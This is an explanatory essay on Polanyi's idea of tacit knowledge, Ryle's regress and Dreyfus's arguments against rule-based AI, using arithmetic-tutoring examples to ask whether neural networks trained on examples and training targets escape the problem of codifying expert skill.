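# Tacit knowledge, the critique of rule-based AI and what deep learning changed

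## Rules, examples and training targets

Tacit knowledge is what a person can use in acting or judging but cannot fully state. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher. In the 1960s, the idea became part of the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that nobody could build an intelligent machine out of written rules, because skilled people do not work from rules they could state. Much of the AI of that time, and for two decades after, did consist of written rules. Today's best-known systems are neural networks, which learn from examples. It is less clear whether that change answers the objection or whether the objection still applies in another form.

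An exchange from primary-school arithmetic shows the difficulty. A tutor asks a pupil by text chat what 6 times 9 + 2 is, and the pupil types 99 instead of 56. The exchange comes from real tutoring transcripts that Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* to test whether a language model can put teachers' unspoken knowledge into words.

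The tutor's reply should depend partly on how the pupil got 99, which isn't obvious. The usual mistake with a sum like this is to add before multiplying, but that gives 6 times 11, which is 66. Since 99 is 9 times 11, the pupil may have added first and then also multiplied by the wrong number, or may have guessed. A good tutor can still find something sensible to say and tell a better reply from a worse one. Cho and colleagues print two replies that GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, gave to this mistake. One asks the pupil for 6 times 9 and then for the result of adding 2. The other works through the whole sum and gives the answer, 56, which leaves the pupil with nothing to do.

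An experienced teacher breaks the promising rule "Never give the answer away" in one of the transcripts, which come from a dataset by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*. A pupil had said, with a question mark, that 15 − 6 was 11. The teacher replied "Ah, almost!" and counted down six numbers from 15 to 9, the answer. We could add an exception for pupils who need to see the method, but we would then have to say which pupils those are. This suggests that the teacher was not following the first rule that comes to mind, though it doesn't prove that no rule exists.

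### Writing the rules

Someone who wants a machine tutor can still try to write the rules. Rule-based AI, also called symbolic AI, uses programs that reason by applying human-written rules to symbols that represent things and facts. A program whose rules come from specialists in one field is called an expert system.

Aleven (2010), in *Rule-Based Cognitive Modeling for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, explains how a small demonstration tutor for adding fractions works. The program keeps a list of facts: the two fractions, the boxes on the screen that the pupil has to fill, and the subgoals still open. Its rules are if-then statements. One is roughly that if there are no subgoals yet, and D1 and D2 are the denominators of the two fractions, then the program should find their least common denominator and set the subgoals of converting both fractions to it and adding them. Other rules allow the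 product of the denominators or any other common multiple, so for 1/6 + 3/8 the program accepts 24, 48 or even 624. After each step the pupil takes, the program generates every step its rules allow at that point and marks the pupil's step wrong if it matches none of them.

The tutor can respond specifically to a mistake only if it has a rule for that mistake. Aleven's example includes a rule with "BUG" in its name that adds the two denominators. If a pupil writes 14 as the common denominator of 1/6 and 3/8, the answer matches that rule, and the program can respond to that error. DataShop's *Cognitive Tutor Data* describes a similar message for pupils who type 5/2 instead of 2/5, which points out that they are confusing numerator and denominator.

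For the pupil who said 99, a rule author might write: if the problem has the form a × b + c, and the answer equals a × (b + c), then remind the pupil that multiplication comes first. That rule catches 66 but not 99. Unless the author has foreseen 99, the program can call the answer wrong and offer a general hint, but it can't diagnose the mistake. The author can always add a rule, but this takes a lot of work. Aleven cites an estimate of 200 to 300 hours of highly skilled work for each hour of instruction, a figure based on sources from 1987 and 2003 that better authoring tools had already reduced by 2010.

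About 500,000 American students a year were using the Cognitive Tutors, the family of programs that Aleven describes. He reports several studies in which students learned more with them than with standard mathematics curricula, though his own laboratory had developed a forerunner of one of the programs. Another advantage of these tutors is that people can read their rules, so when a tutor misjudges a pupil, its author can look for the line responsible.

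### Learning from replies

The other way to build the tutor is to train a neural network instead of writing rules. Developers collect conversations that end in a pupil's mistake, together with what a good tutor said next, and adjust the network until its outputs resemble the good tutor's replies. The dataset of Wang and colleagues has the right form for this. It contains 700 excerpts from real chat tutoring with first- to fifth-grade pupils, and experienced teachers wrote the replies.

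A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable multipliers called weights. In a language model, the text of the chat is converted into numbers. The network multiplies these by weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple function, and repeats the process through many layers. The output is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The weights start out random, and at that stage the output is gibberish.

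Training needs a measure of how bad the network's output is, called the loss. Suppose the teacher's reply is "What is 6 times 9?" and the network has reached "times". If it gives the teacher's next word, "9", a probability of 0.05, the usual loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.05, or about 3.0. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is about 0.7, and at a probability of 1 it is zero. The training program works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After many such steps, the network gives high probability to the sort of thing teachers write. No one has given it the rule that multiplication comes before addition, or that a discouraged child needs a kind word. Whatever it has learned about either is spread across the weights, so no one can look up the line responsible.

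The training target is the quantity that training adjusts the system to improve. In this example it is how closely the network's reply matches the teacher's words, which is not the same as good tutoring. Cho and colleagues mention that more than one teacher had written a reply to some of the mistakes. Where two good replies differ, a network that reproduces one perfectly still incurs a loss on the other, and a reply better than both would score badly against each of them.

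Seven hundred examples are also very few. Wang and colleagues trained two smaller language models further, found their replies very poor, and left them out of the comparison. Builders now usually start with a large model that has been through pretraining, the first stage of training, where it learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of text. The teachers' examples then only have to steer what the model has already learned.

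### Codification, and thin and thick targets

Codification means writing knowledge down as rules, criteria or data fields that other people or machines can apply. Aleven's if-then rules are a clear example. Wang and colleagues also codified knowledge, even though they had examples to work from. They worked for several months with four mathematics teachers, two of whom rewrote tutors' replies, about 20 conversations at a time. In regular meetings, these two explained what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. This work produced three fields to fill in for each reply: the pupil's type of error, the teacher's strategy and the intention behind the strategy. For a reply to the pupil who said 99, the entries might be "guess", "ask a question" and "diagnose the mistake".

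Entries like these let one count and compare replies, or give a novice somewhere to start, but they do not contain the question the teacher would ask. Some of the categories are coarse. "Imprecise", for example, covers both a pupil whose answer is too loose and a tutor who is too picky about its form, which call for nearly opposite replies. For errors that fit nowhere, the scheme offers "not sure" and "none of the above", which the researchers asked teachers to use sparingly. Wang and colleagues concede that novices and models who follow the scheme may get incomplete information, because it condenses what the experts know.

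Training targets can be incomplete in the same way, to varying degrees. A thin target records a small, easily checked part of what an expert judges by. For the tutor, a thin target would be whether the pupil's next message contains 56. A program can check that instantly, and the reply that simply announced 56 would probably do very well on it. A thicker target would record more of the expert's criteria, for instance by having teachers rate whether the reply helps the pupil find the mistake and whether it is kind. A still thicker target would be whether the pupil can do such sums alone a month later. Each step up takes more work, and people will disagree more about the result. Matching a teacher's exact words is hard to place on this scale, because that target includes everything the teacher typed but none of the considerations behind it.

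The words "thin" and "thick" come from philosophy, where they mean something slightly different. In *Thick Description*, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz retells the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of two boys who rapidly close their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A camera would record the same movement for both. A thick description, in Ryle's sense, includes the purpose that makes one of them a wink, and Geertz stressed what such details mean in a particular culture. In 1985, Bernard Williams wrote about thick concepts, such as courage or cruelty, which both evaluate and describe an act, whereas thin concepts such as "good" and "right" provide little or no description. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* quotes Williams as calling thick concepts both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". Thick descriptions need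 not evaluate anything, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out.

For training targets, the contrast between thick and thin is a matter of how much a record captures, which makes it a difference of degree and closer to Ryle's camera than to Williams's ethics. A target can be thick without containing a word like "courageous". The instruction "rate this reply from 0 to 10 for kindness" uses a thick concept in Williams's sense, but the rating it produces is a thin target because it records only a number.

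### From Polanyi to language models

Polanyi set out his account of personal and unstated knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Dreyfus attacked the AI research of the day in *Alchemy and AI* (1965), written for the RAND Corporation, and at book length in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Expert systems boomed commercially in the 1980s, but getting rules out of experts was slow and the rules were never complete, a problem known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Neural networks were already decades old in 2012, when one won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In the years that followed, deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, took over much of the field. Language models have been its most visible product since. *International AI Safety Report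 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and notes that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training.

That last point matters because developers have to decide what counts as a better answer in the later stages of training, and pretraining text does not settle that. Sometimes people write down rules even earlier, when they select the examples. To find pupils' mistakes in the transcripts, Wang and colleagues searched for a tutor's question, a pupil's reply, and then a message from the tutor containing one of seven expressions, including "not quite", "good try" and "recheck". This hand-written rule determined which examples were included, so it left out mistakes that tutors answered with other phrases.

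Newer work still uses such rules. *HACHIMI-II* (2026), a paper on simulating pupils, includes written instructions for classifying a pupil's likely next error. One category is for choosing the wrong operation, and another is for carrying out a step incorrectly. A further category, "non-codable confusion", is for a pupil who is probably confused but whose confusion is "not stable enough to code" as one specific error. The pupil who said 99 may well belong in this last category.

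People who build systems from examples no longer write the rules of tutoring, but they still label examples, choose between pairs of replies, and write criteria for graders and automatic checks on answers. What must people still write down, and what does it leave out?

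## Polanyi on why experts know more than they can tell

Polanyi thought that any written account of a skill leaves out something the skilled person relies on. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) recalled that his inquiry began about twenty years earlier, when he asked how scientists make discoveries. He found no rules for hitting on a good idea and no firm rules for confirming or refuting it afterwards. He then looked for the same ability in everyday acts such as recognising a face, riding a bicycle or feeling one's way with a stick.

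"There are things that we know but cannot tell", wrote Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*. "Cannot tell" could mean at least three things here:

- The expert cannot state the rule now. A good tutor picks a good reply and, if someone asks, can't say how.
- Nobody could state it. No observer, however patient or well equipped, could write a rule that picks the same replies.
- Stating it would not transfer the skill. Someone could write a correct rule, but a novice who learned it by heart would tutor no better.

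A rule-based tutor would be impossible only if nobody could state the rule. If tutors merely can't state their own rules, someone else might work them out by watching. A rule that is useless to a novice might still be enough for a computer, which can do calculations that a novice has no time for. Polanyi did not separate these claims, and his examples support some better than others.

### Clues and wholes

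Someone using a stick for the first time to feel their way in the dark notices it jerking against their palm. With practice, the jerks fade from notice and they feel the tip of the stick touching things. In Polanyi's terms, they now have focal awareness of the object at the far end, which means they attend to it. They are still aware of the pressure in their hand, but this awareness is subsidiary, which means they rely on the pressure to attend to the object. Polanyi called this a from-to relation, because we attend from clues, such as the pressure, to the whole that they make up. He called the act of joining the clues together tacit knowing.

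In one of Polanyi's demonstrations, a finger seen through a pinhole in a sheet of paper seems to swell as you move it closer to your eye. Without the paper it seems to stay the same size, because you are also relying on things at the edge of your vision. You could look at those things directly, but nobody can directly experience other clues, such as the contraction of the eye muscles. Subsidiary awareness is therefore not the same as unconsciousness. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling every part of the body, but can't name the principles that keep him upright.

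Attending to the clues disrupts the performance. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can paralyse himself, and a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball. If you repeat the word "table" twenty times while attending to your lips and tongue, it turns into noise. Polanyi thought this was partly a matter of logic, because nobody can attend only to one thing while relying on it to attend to something else.

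The pianist can't play fluently while studying his fingers, but someone else can film them and describe what they do. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify the parts of a skill and that this may help in training, but he considered such studies always incomplete, because the learner still has to find the knack of putting the parts together. The example gives a reason why performers often can't state what they do and why a stated rule might get in their way. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues draw a useful distinction between tacit knowledge that a new question can bring out and the kind that disappears when someone makes it explicit. They put the pianist in the second group. Their model is a computer memory they designed themselves, so it proves little about pianists, but for that memory they can still state the general law behind what a full explanation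 destroys.

Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, defends a stronger reading. Anyone who examines the clues they rely on must use other clues to see them, so every description misses some. This is a good reason to expect that no description of a skill will ever be complete. However, a rule can leave out a great deal and still produce the right reply. To show that nobody could write an adequate rule, Lowney would have to show that the clues it misses change the result.

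Polanyi's example of recognising a face has the same limits. We can pick out a face we know among a million and usually can't say how. Polanyi describes how the British police of the time got round this with a slide file of 550 facial features, from which a witness chose the eyes, lips and chin closest to the ones he remembered. The composite picture was only one clue among others. Even a real photograph may not be enough. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over pictures of his suspected accomplice, Gold, and recognised him only in a film of him walking about. Witnesses clearly know more than they can describe, but we can infer little from their descriptions about what someone else might work out by measuring a thousand photographs.

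Polanyi also cites an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary. They briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after some of them. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock when a shock syllable appeared, but they couldn't identify those syllables when asked. According to Polanyi, another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result for some years before accepting it. Polanyi took it as striking confirmation that people can acquire knowledge they can't tell. But the experimenters could have said which syllables preceded a shock, since they had chosen them.

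### The bicycle

Polanyi's best-known example is riding a bicycle, and he supplied the rule for keeping balance. If a bicycle moving at speed *v* leans by an angle α, the rider must steer towards that side, along a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/α.

The formula comes from balancing two effects. Gravity tips a leaning bicycle further over. Steering toward the lean tips it back up, and this effect grows with *v*²/*r*. The two cancel when *v*²/*r* = *g* tan α, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a small angle in radians, tan α is nearly equal to α, which gives *r* ≈ *v*²/(*g*α). At 5 metres per second with a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. Doubling the lean reduces it to about 14 metres, and halving the speed instead reduces it to about 7.

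The formula is little help to a learner, who would have to judge his speed and angle, work out the radius and turn it into a handlebar position before he fell. Even following it perfectly wouldn't be enough, because at the radius it gives, the two effects merely cancel. A bicycle holding a steady lean keeps it and goes round in a circle, while one that is already falling carries on falling. To come upright, the rider has to steer more tightly than the formula requires and then ease off, and the formula doesn't give the timing. It also fails at very low speeds, where many learners start. According to the Swiss Physical Society's *Physics of bicycle riding*, the balancing force is then too weak, and a related force takes over that depends on how quickly the rider turns the handlebars. Polanyi himself called such knowledge "ineffectual, unless known tacitly".

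Gourlay (2005) argues in *Tacit knowledge* that Polanyi was completely wrong about how cyclists balance, but his evidence is about how a turn begins, so it doesn't refute Polanyi's formula, which describes a bicycle that is already leaning. The evidence comes from Doyle (1988), who used the marks of wet tyres on a dry surface to show that a rider entering a turn quickly first steers briefly away from it. Doyle also found that most riders believe they start a turn by steering into it.

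Gourlay's stronger objection is that Polanyi had no evidence that riders follow such a rule. Polanyi wrote in *Personal Knowledge* that skilful people observe rules which are "not known as such to the person following them" (quoted in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts*, 2020). But a formula can fit what a bicycle does without being a rule that the rider follows. The rider might stay up by turning the handlebars according to how fast the bicycle is tipping, and the bicycle partly steers itself.

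Riders can't state the rule for riding a bicycle, but a physicist can state a fair approximation, so the example counts against the claim that nobody could state one. It is much better evidence for the claim that stating a rule would not transfer the skill. The sociologist Harry Collins, who separates the tacit knowledge of bodies from that of communities, takes roughly this view. Cheng (2026) reports in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that Collins thinks the physics of riding is fully explicable and that people can't calculate fast enough to use it.

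Cheng disagrees, arguing that in a real skill the right value of each variable depends continuously on all the others, and that no set of separate if-then rules can capture this. That may well be true of if-then rules, but Polanyi's formula relates three continuous variables in one line, and physicists routinely write equations for variables that affect one another. Slow calculation may not be the whole obstacle either. Polanyi mentions that people who put on spectacles that swap left and right are helpless for days, even though they know the rule is to swap everything back.

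### Maxims and apprentices

Polanyi thought stated rules could help, but only someone who can fit them into a practical knowledge of the art. He called these rules maxims and held that they "cannot replace" that knowledge, as brettworks quotes him. "Never give the answer away" is one such maxim. An experienced teacher can use it as a reminder and knows when to drop it, as did the teacher who counted down from 15 to 9. A novice who has only the maxim can't recognize a pupil who needs an exception.

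A maxim can become more useful as a learner's skill grows. Polanyi imagines someone who has never seen a car and learns a driving manual by heart. The learner first has to match the illustrations to the pedals and levers, then tries out the instructions at the wheel, and eventually drives with the text at the back of his mind. The manual helps him, so stating a rule can transfer part of a skill when the learner also practises.

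Polanyi thought that experts pass on what they cannot put into words through apprenticeship. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* quotes his remark in *Personal Knowledge* that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master unconsciously picks up the rules of the art, even rules the master could not state. People learn connoisseurship, the trained ability to recognise and judge things by their look, sound or feel, in the same way. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. They can read the symptoms of each disease in a textbook, but they have to learn at the bedside what those symptoms look like. Classifying insects, of which about 800,000 species were known in 1962, takes many years of practice to master.

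Polanyi argued that masters can teach these skills without being able to tell all they know. Teaching works, he said, only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to bridge the gap between the instruction and the act, and in doing so discovers what the teacher could not tell. This is a fair description of learning to read an X-ray, but it also applies to learning what the word "table" means from someone who points at one. Polanyi accepted this. He held that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, since someone has to understand even the most explicit statement. But if the point holds for every statement, it can't explain why an expert's skill is harder to write down than a train timetable.

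### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He rejected the idea that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then following it. Considering a rule, he argued, is itself something people do well or badly. A tutor may think of the wrong rule, or misapply the right one to her pupil. If every intelligent act required an earlier act of considering a rule, she would need a rule for choosing her rule, another for applying it, and further rules for choosing and applying those, so she would never answer the pupil. Since people do act intelligently, Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is not a matter of knowing that certain things are true.

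Intellectualists think that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended this view in *Knowing How* (2001) against Gilbert Ryle's regress argument. The regress starts only if whoever does something uses knowledge of how to do it, and whoever uses a piece of knowledge first considers it. Stanley and Williamson replied that the first premise holds only for intentional actions, since people digest food without knowing how to digest. They argued that the second premise is false if "considering" means deliberately bringing something to mind, because a person opening a door uses the knowledge that turning the knob will open it, usually without stopping to think so. If considering happens automatically, it isn't an intentional action and needs no further know-how, so the regress stops in that case too.

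This seems a good reply to the regress in that form. A person can be guided by knowledge without consulting it, so Ryle's argument doesn't prove that no rule lies behind a skill. But the reply doesn't help anyone who wants to get the rule out of an expert. On Stanley and Williamson's view, knowing how to ride a bicycle means knowing of some way of riding that it is a way for you to ride, and thinking of it in a practical manner. Someone who watches a cyclist and thinks "that is a way to ride" may know the same fact and still be unable to ride. Critics such as John Koethe have objected that the "practical manner" brings back the know-how that the theory was supposed to explain. Both sides agree that hearing the fact stated would not be enough to make someone a cyclist, but neither has shown that nobody could state the rule.

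### Polanyi and Turing at Manchester

In the same year, Polanyi used an older form of the regress to argue against thinking machines. On 27 October 1949 he took part in a discussion at the University of Manchester with Alan Turing, the mathematician Max Newman and several others. Blum (2010) published Polanyi's notes for the discussion in *Michael Polanyi*. In them, Polanyi quoted Immanuel Kant's remark that deciding whether something falls under a rule would require another rule, and applying that rule would also require judgement. Polanyi added a legal example. Reformers in France and Switzerland had tried to make judges apply the written codes strictly, but a body of interpretation had grown up around the codes anyway.

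A machine avoids part of this regress. A program can test whether a pupil has typed 56 without considering or interpreting the rule, because the machine is built to compare characters. The difficulty returns when the rule uses a word such as "guess". The programmer must then specify which messages count as guesses, and keep defining terms until each one refers to something the machine can detect. The regress alone doesn't settle whether this is possible. Wittgenstein's later remarks on following a rule also bear on this difficulty.

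The notes give most weight to the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of axioms and exact rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Polanyi argued that mathematicians can see by reflection that such a statement is true, add it to the axioms and start again, and that no machine could do this. Newman replied that a definite rule generates these statements, so a machine could produce them too. Another problem is that seeing that the statement is true depends on knowing that the original axioms are consistent, which mathematicians can't always establish.

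Later in the discussion Polanyi said that a machine is fully specifiable, while a mind is not. Jack Copeland's edition of the minutes, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, records Turing's reply that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. Turing added that it would be impossible to find the program inserted into even quite a simple machine, and that we are in the same position with the brain. Polanyi objected that one can't decide logical problems by empirical methods. The minutes are an anonymous rough draft, so both men may have said much more. Blum notes that Wolfe Mays, who was there, thought they were partly talking past each other, since Turing meant the brain and Polanyi the mind.

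Polanyi later developed his side in a 1951 essay, which the Polanyi Society traces to this meeting. He argued that a formal system works only with "unformalized supplements" from the person using it, who has to know what its symbols mean and accept its proofs as proofs. This may be right, but it applies equally to a pocket calculator, which adds correctly whether or not its user understands addition.

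Turing's reply is a stronger objection to the claim that nobody could state an expert's rules. Someone wrote the program in his simple machine and so stated its rule, even if no observer could work out that rule from the outside. The failure of experts and their observers to find a rule is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Polanyi could answer that his claim was logical and never rested on such failures, but then the cyclist and the witness, who can't say what they know, are not evidence for it.

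## Dreyfus's arguments against rule-based AI

In the early 1960s, Hubert Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when his students told him that computers had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete. According to Brey's *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001), his brother Stuart was a computer specialist at RAND, and through him RAND hired Dreyfus to assess its AI research, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led. Newell and Simon objected to his report, *Alchemy and AI*, but RAND released it anyway. Dreyfus criticized particular programs and the beliefs behind them, whereas Polanyi had written about skill in general.

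### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon gave the best-known statement of their belief in a lecture published in 1976. They hypothesised that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. Such a system is a machine that stores symbols, combines them into expressions and changes those expressions according to rules. "Sufficient" means that a large enough system of this kind, properly organised, can be intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything intelligent, including a person, will turn out to be such a system.

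Aleven's fractions tutor is a small system of this kind, and it responds only to the form of its symbols. Brey explains that a computer can process the symbol "dog" without understanding what the word means.

Newell and Simon had working programs, but Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, quotes them as saying that their main evidence was that nobody had proposed a specific alternative. He called this the "what else could it be" defence. The argument is fair as long as there is no alternative, but it doesn't show that people think the way the programs do.

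### Four assumptions

*What Computers Still Can't Do* is a revised edition of the 1972 book, and it traces the confidence of AI researchers to four assumptions.

The biological assumption is that the brain works at some level by on/off operations, as a digital computer does. Neurons seem to fit this assumption because each one either fires or doesn't. Dreyfus replied that such firing makes the brain digital only if each pulse stands for a symbol. If the pulse rate matters instead, the brain relies on a continuous quantity, as a slide rule does. The mathematician John von Neumann had suggested in 1956 that nerves work partly this way. Dreyfus added that even a digital brain might be a huge network of randomly connected neurons, which would contain no rules of the kind Newell and Simon were looking for.

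The psychological assumption is that the mind, consciously or not, applies formal rules to pieces of information. Dreyfus replied that planets don't solve the differential equations that describe their motion. A rule can likewise fit someone's behaviour without producing it. Gourlay made the same objection to Polanyi's bicycle formula.

The epistemological assumption is more cautious. On this view, people may follow no rules, but rules could still describe all their intelligent behavior, and a computer could use those rules to reproduce it. Dreyfus granted that a formula can describe what a bicycle rider achieves, but argued that this kind of description is not enough to reproduce a skill. His main example was language. Noam Chomsky and other linguists had found rules that separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but a machine that talks to people also has to know what a sentence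 means on a given occasion. "The idea is in the pen" makes sense in a conversation about promising authors, although it breaks any rule about which objects fit into pens. We could add a rule for figurative uses, but speakers could break that one too. Dreyfus admitted that speakers may only feel that they can keep breaking rules indefinitely, so he didn't treat this argument as a refutation of the assumption.

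The ontological assumption is that everything relevant to intelligence breaks down into separate facts, each with its own fixed meaning. The computer scientist John McCarthy had written "I am at home" as a formula and treated a situation as the complete state of the world at one instant. Dreyfus pointed out that someone can be at home while standing in the back yard, and can be inside a house he owns but not be at home because he hasn't moved his furniture in. Being at home therefore depends on more than location. A programmer could add facts about ownership and furniture, so Dreyfus had to show that the list of additions would never end.

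### The regress of situations

Dreyfus starts from an example by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on machine translation. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that this is a playpen, since toy boxes don't fit into writing pens. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, proposed giving the program common-sense knowledge of geometry. Dreyfus answered that if someone whispers the same sentence in a James Bond film, the box may well be in a fountain pen. The usual sizes of boxes and pens are the same in both cases, so knowing them isn't enough to tell which kind of pen is meant.

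The argument then goes as follows:

1. A rule-based program interprets a sentence by applying rules to facts.
2. Which facts matter, and what they count for, depends on the situation. The usual size of a box settles the sentence in a nursery but not in a spy film.
3. The program must therefore recognise the situation, and it can do this only from further facts, such as who is speaking and how.
4. Which of these further facts matter depends on a wider situation. A whisper suggests secrecy in a spy film, but in a nursery it may only mean that a baby is asleep.
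5. The program then needs a rule for recognising the wider situation, and so on without end, unless some facts mean the same everywhere or something other than a rule stops the regress.

Dreyfus rejected the idea of facts with a fixed meaning because nobody had come up with any. He thought people avoid the regress because they are already in a situation and carry over expectations from a moment ago about what is worth noticing, so they never have to identify their situation from outside. He considered giving a machine a baby's reflexes, such as responding to smiles, and letting it learn the rest. He said that no one in AI was working on this at the time, and that it would not explain how fixed responses grow into flexible ones.

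Stanley and Williamson's reply to Ryle doesn't answer Dreyfus's regress, which is about finding the facts a rule should apply to, not about considering the rule.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky, had already attacked an earlier version of this argument. In 1965 Dreyfus had argued that a program must fix the meaning of every word in a sentence before it can fix the meaning of any, which is circular. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) replied with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither equation alone determines x or y, but adding them gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. A program by Adolfo Guzman could already do something similar with pictures. It divided a line drawing into separate solid objects by combining information from the places where lines meet, each of which is ambiguous on its own.

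This resolves the circle but not the regress, which concerns how a program could decide what matters. Whoever wrote the two equations had already decided that only x and y mattered.

Papert's other objection is stronger. Dreyfus had written that someone betting on a horse race may need to know whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or whether the jockey has just fought with the owner. A machine that ignores such things to finish its calculation will sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert answered that any human will also sometimes do worse than another human, and he called Dreyfus's mistake the "superhuman human fallacy". A program doesn't have to consider every fact that might matter. It can consider a few and then guess, as people do, and what matters then is how good its guesses are. Papert agreed that resolving ambiguity was a serious practical problem, but he saw no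 sign that Dreyfus understood where the difficulty lay.

The philosopher Bernard Williams reviewed the 1972 book in The New York Review of Books. He accepted that the regress may stop at facts about how people live and what they find natural, but he saw no reason why these facts should be inexplicable. If someone can explain them, it's unclear why nobody could build them, or a weaker version of them, into a machine. Williams also doubted that human intelligence comes only as a whole, and he suggested studying simpler animals and partial abilities. The review pleased at least some of the researchers Dreyfus criticized, and a letter from the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (1973) called it "very welcome".

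Dreyfus replied in the letters pages of The New York Review of Books in June 1974 that he had never claimed to prove AI impossible. He had found that programs succeeded where their authors could list in advance everything that might matter. In draughts, for example, the colour and position of the pieces matter but their temperature does not. Programs failed where nobody could draw up such a list, as in translation. His latest examples were a program by Terry Winograd that could discuss toy blocks, and Eugene Charniak's unsuccessful attempt to write one that understood children's stories. Williams apologised for overlooking the disclaimer, but he still thought the philosophical arguments were mostly of the wrong type to show anything relevant.

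Dreyfus bases his prediction on a pattern of failures and disclaims having a proof, so later successes by AI programs can overturn the prediction.

### The toy box and the frame problem

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named a related difficulty, the frame problem, in 1969. Suppose that John's toy box is red and stands in the playpen, and his mother moves it to a shelf. The program has a rule that an object is wherever someone has just moved it, so it can deduce that the box is on the shelf. It can't deduce that the box is still red, because it has no rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour. The programmer could add that rule, along with similar ones for shape, weight and owner. With 20 kinds of action and 50 kinds of fact, this could take nearly 1,000 rules, most of them about what an action doesn't change.

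An obvious remedy is a default rule that anything no other rule mentions stays the same. The box then stays red, but if the program has recorded that the car is in the playpen, the car stays there too. The programmer can add a rule that the contents of a box move with it, but this fails if John's mother tips the toys out before moving the box. Logicians have since found compact ways to write defaults and exceptions, and many of them regard the original problem as largely solved, but someone still has to think of the exceptions. Philosophers have therefore extended the name "frame problem" to the wider question of how anyone can tell which of the many things they know are affected by an event. This question is very close to Dreyfus's regress.

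The commonsense knowledge problem is how to give a program the knowledge that everyone takes for granted. Minsky guessed that a machine would need about a hundred thousand "elements of knowledge" to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million should be enough for a very great intelligence. He told doubters to multiply the figures by ten. Dreyfus thought there were three difficulties that a count of facts left out: organising the facts so that a program can draw conclusions from them, expressing skills as statements, and finding the relevant facts at the right moment.

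In 1984, Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down commonsense facts despite Dreyfus's objections. One of Lenat's examples shows the difficulty: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Here "it" means the dog, but if the second sentence were "She smashed it", "it" would mean the window. Dreyfus thought that readers settle such cases by imagining themselves in Mary's place, not by looking up facts about dogs and windows. Even if he was right about readers, it doesn't follow that a program would have to do the same.

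Dreyfus had a stronger argument about finding the relevant facts. Lenat agreed that a search tends to slow down as facts accumulate, and he proposed adding knowledge about which knowledge to use. Dreyfus objected that this would add more to search through, whereas people who know more about a person or situation usually find it easier to recall what is relevant. Papert had complained years earlier that Dreyfus imagined computers reading a whole telephone directory to find one number, when alphabetical order makes that unnecessary. But alphabetical order doesn't help someone who has only the number, who would have to read half the book on average, as Papert himself noted. An index speeds up the searches its maker expected, and it is hard to predict which ones an ordinary conversation will require.

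### From novice to expert

By 1979 Dreyfus had come to think that common sense consists largely of skills. He conceded later that he had lacked an argument against someone who said that skills are themselves stored facts and rules. His brother Stuart supplied one, a description of how people acquire a skill in five stages. In chess, the stages go roughly like this:

- A novice follows rules about features that anyone can pick out without understanding the position, such as the total value of each side's pieces.
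- An advanced beginner also notices things that depend on the position, such as a weakness on the king's side.
- A competent player chooses a goal and looks for whatever bears on it.
- A proficient player sees at a glance where the game is heading and which features stand out, for example that White must attack on the king's side.
- An expert sees immediately what to do, and the right move "just pops into his or her head".

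The Dreyfus brothers saw no reason to think an expert still uses the novice's rules. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of expert systems, had suggested that people who once learned to tie their shoelaces by a rule still follow it unconsciously. Dreyfus compared this to claiming that cyclists who learned with training wheels still ride with invisible ones.

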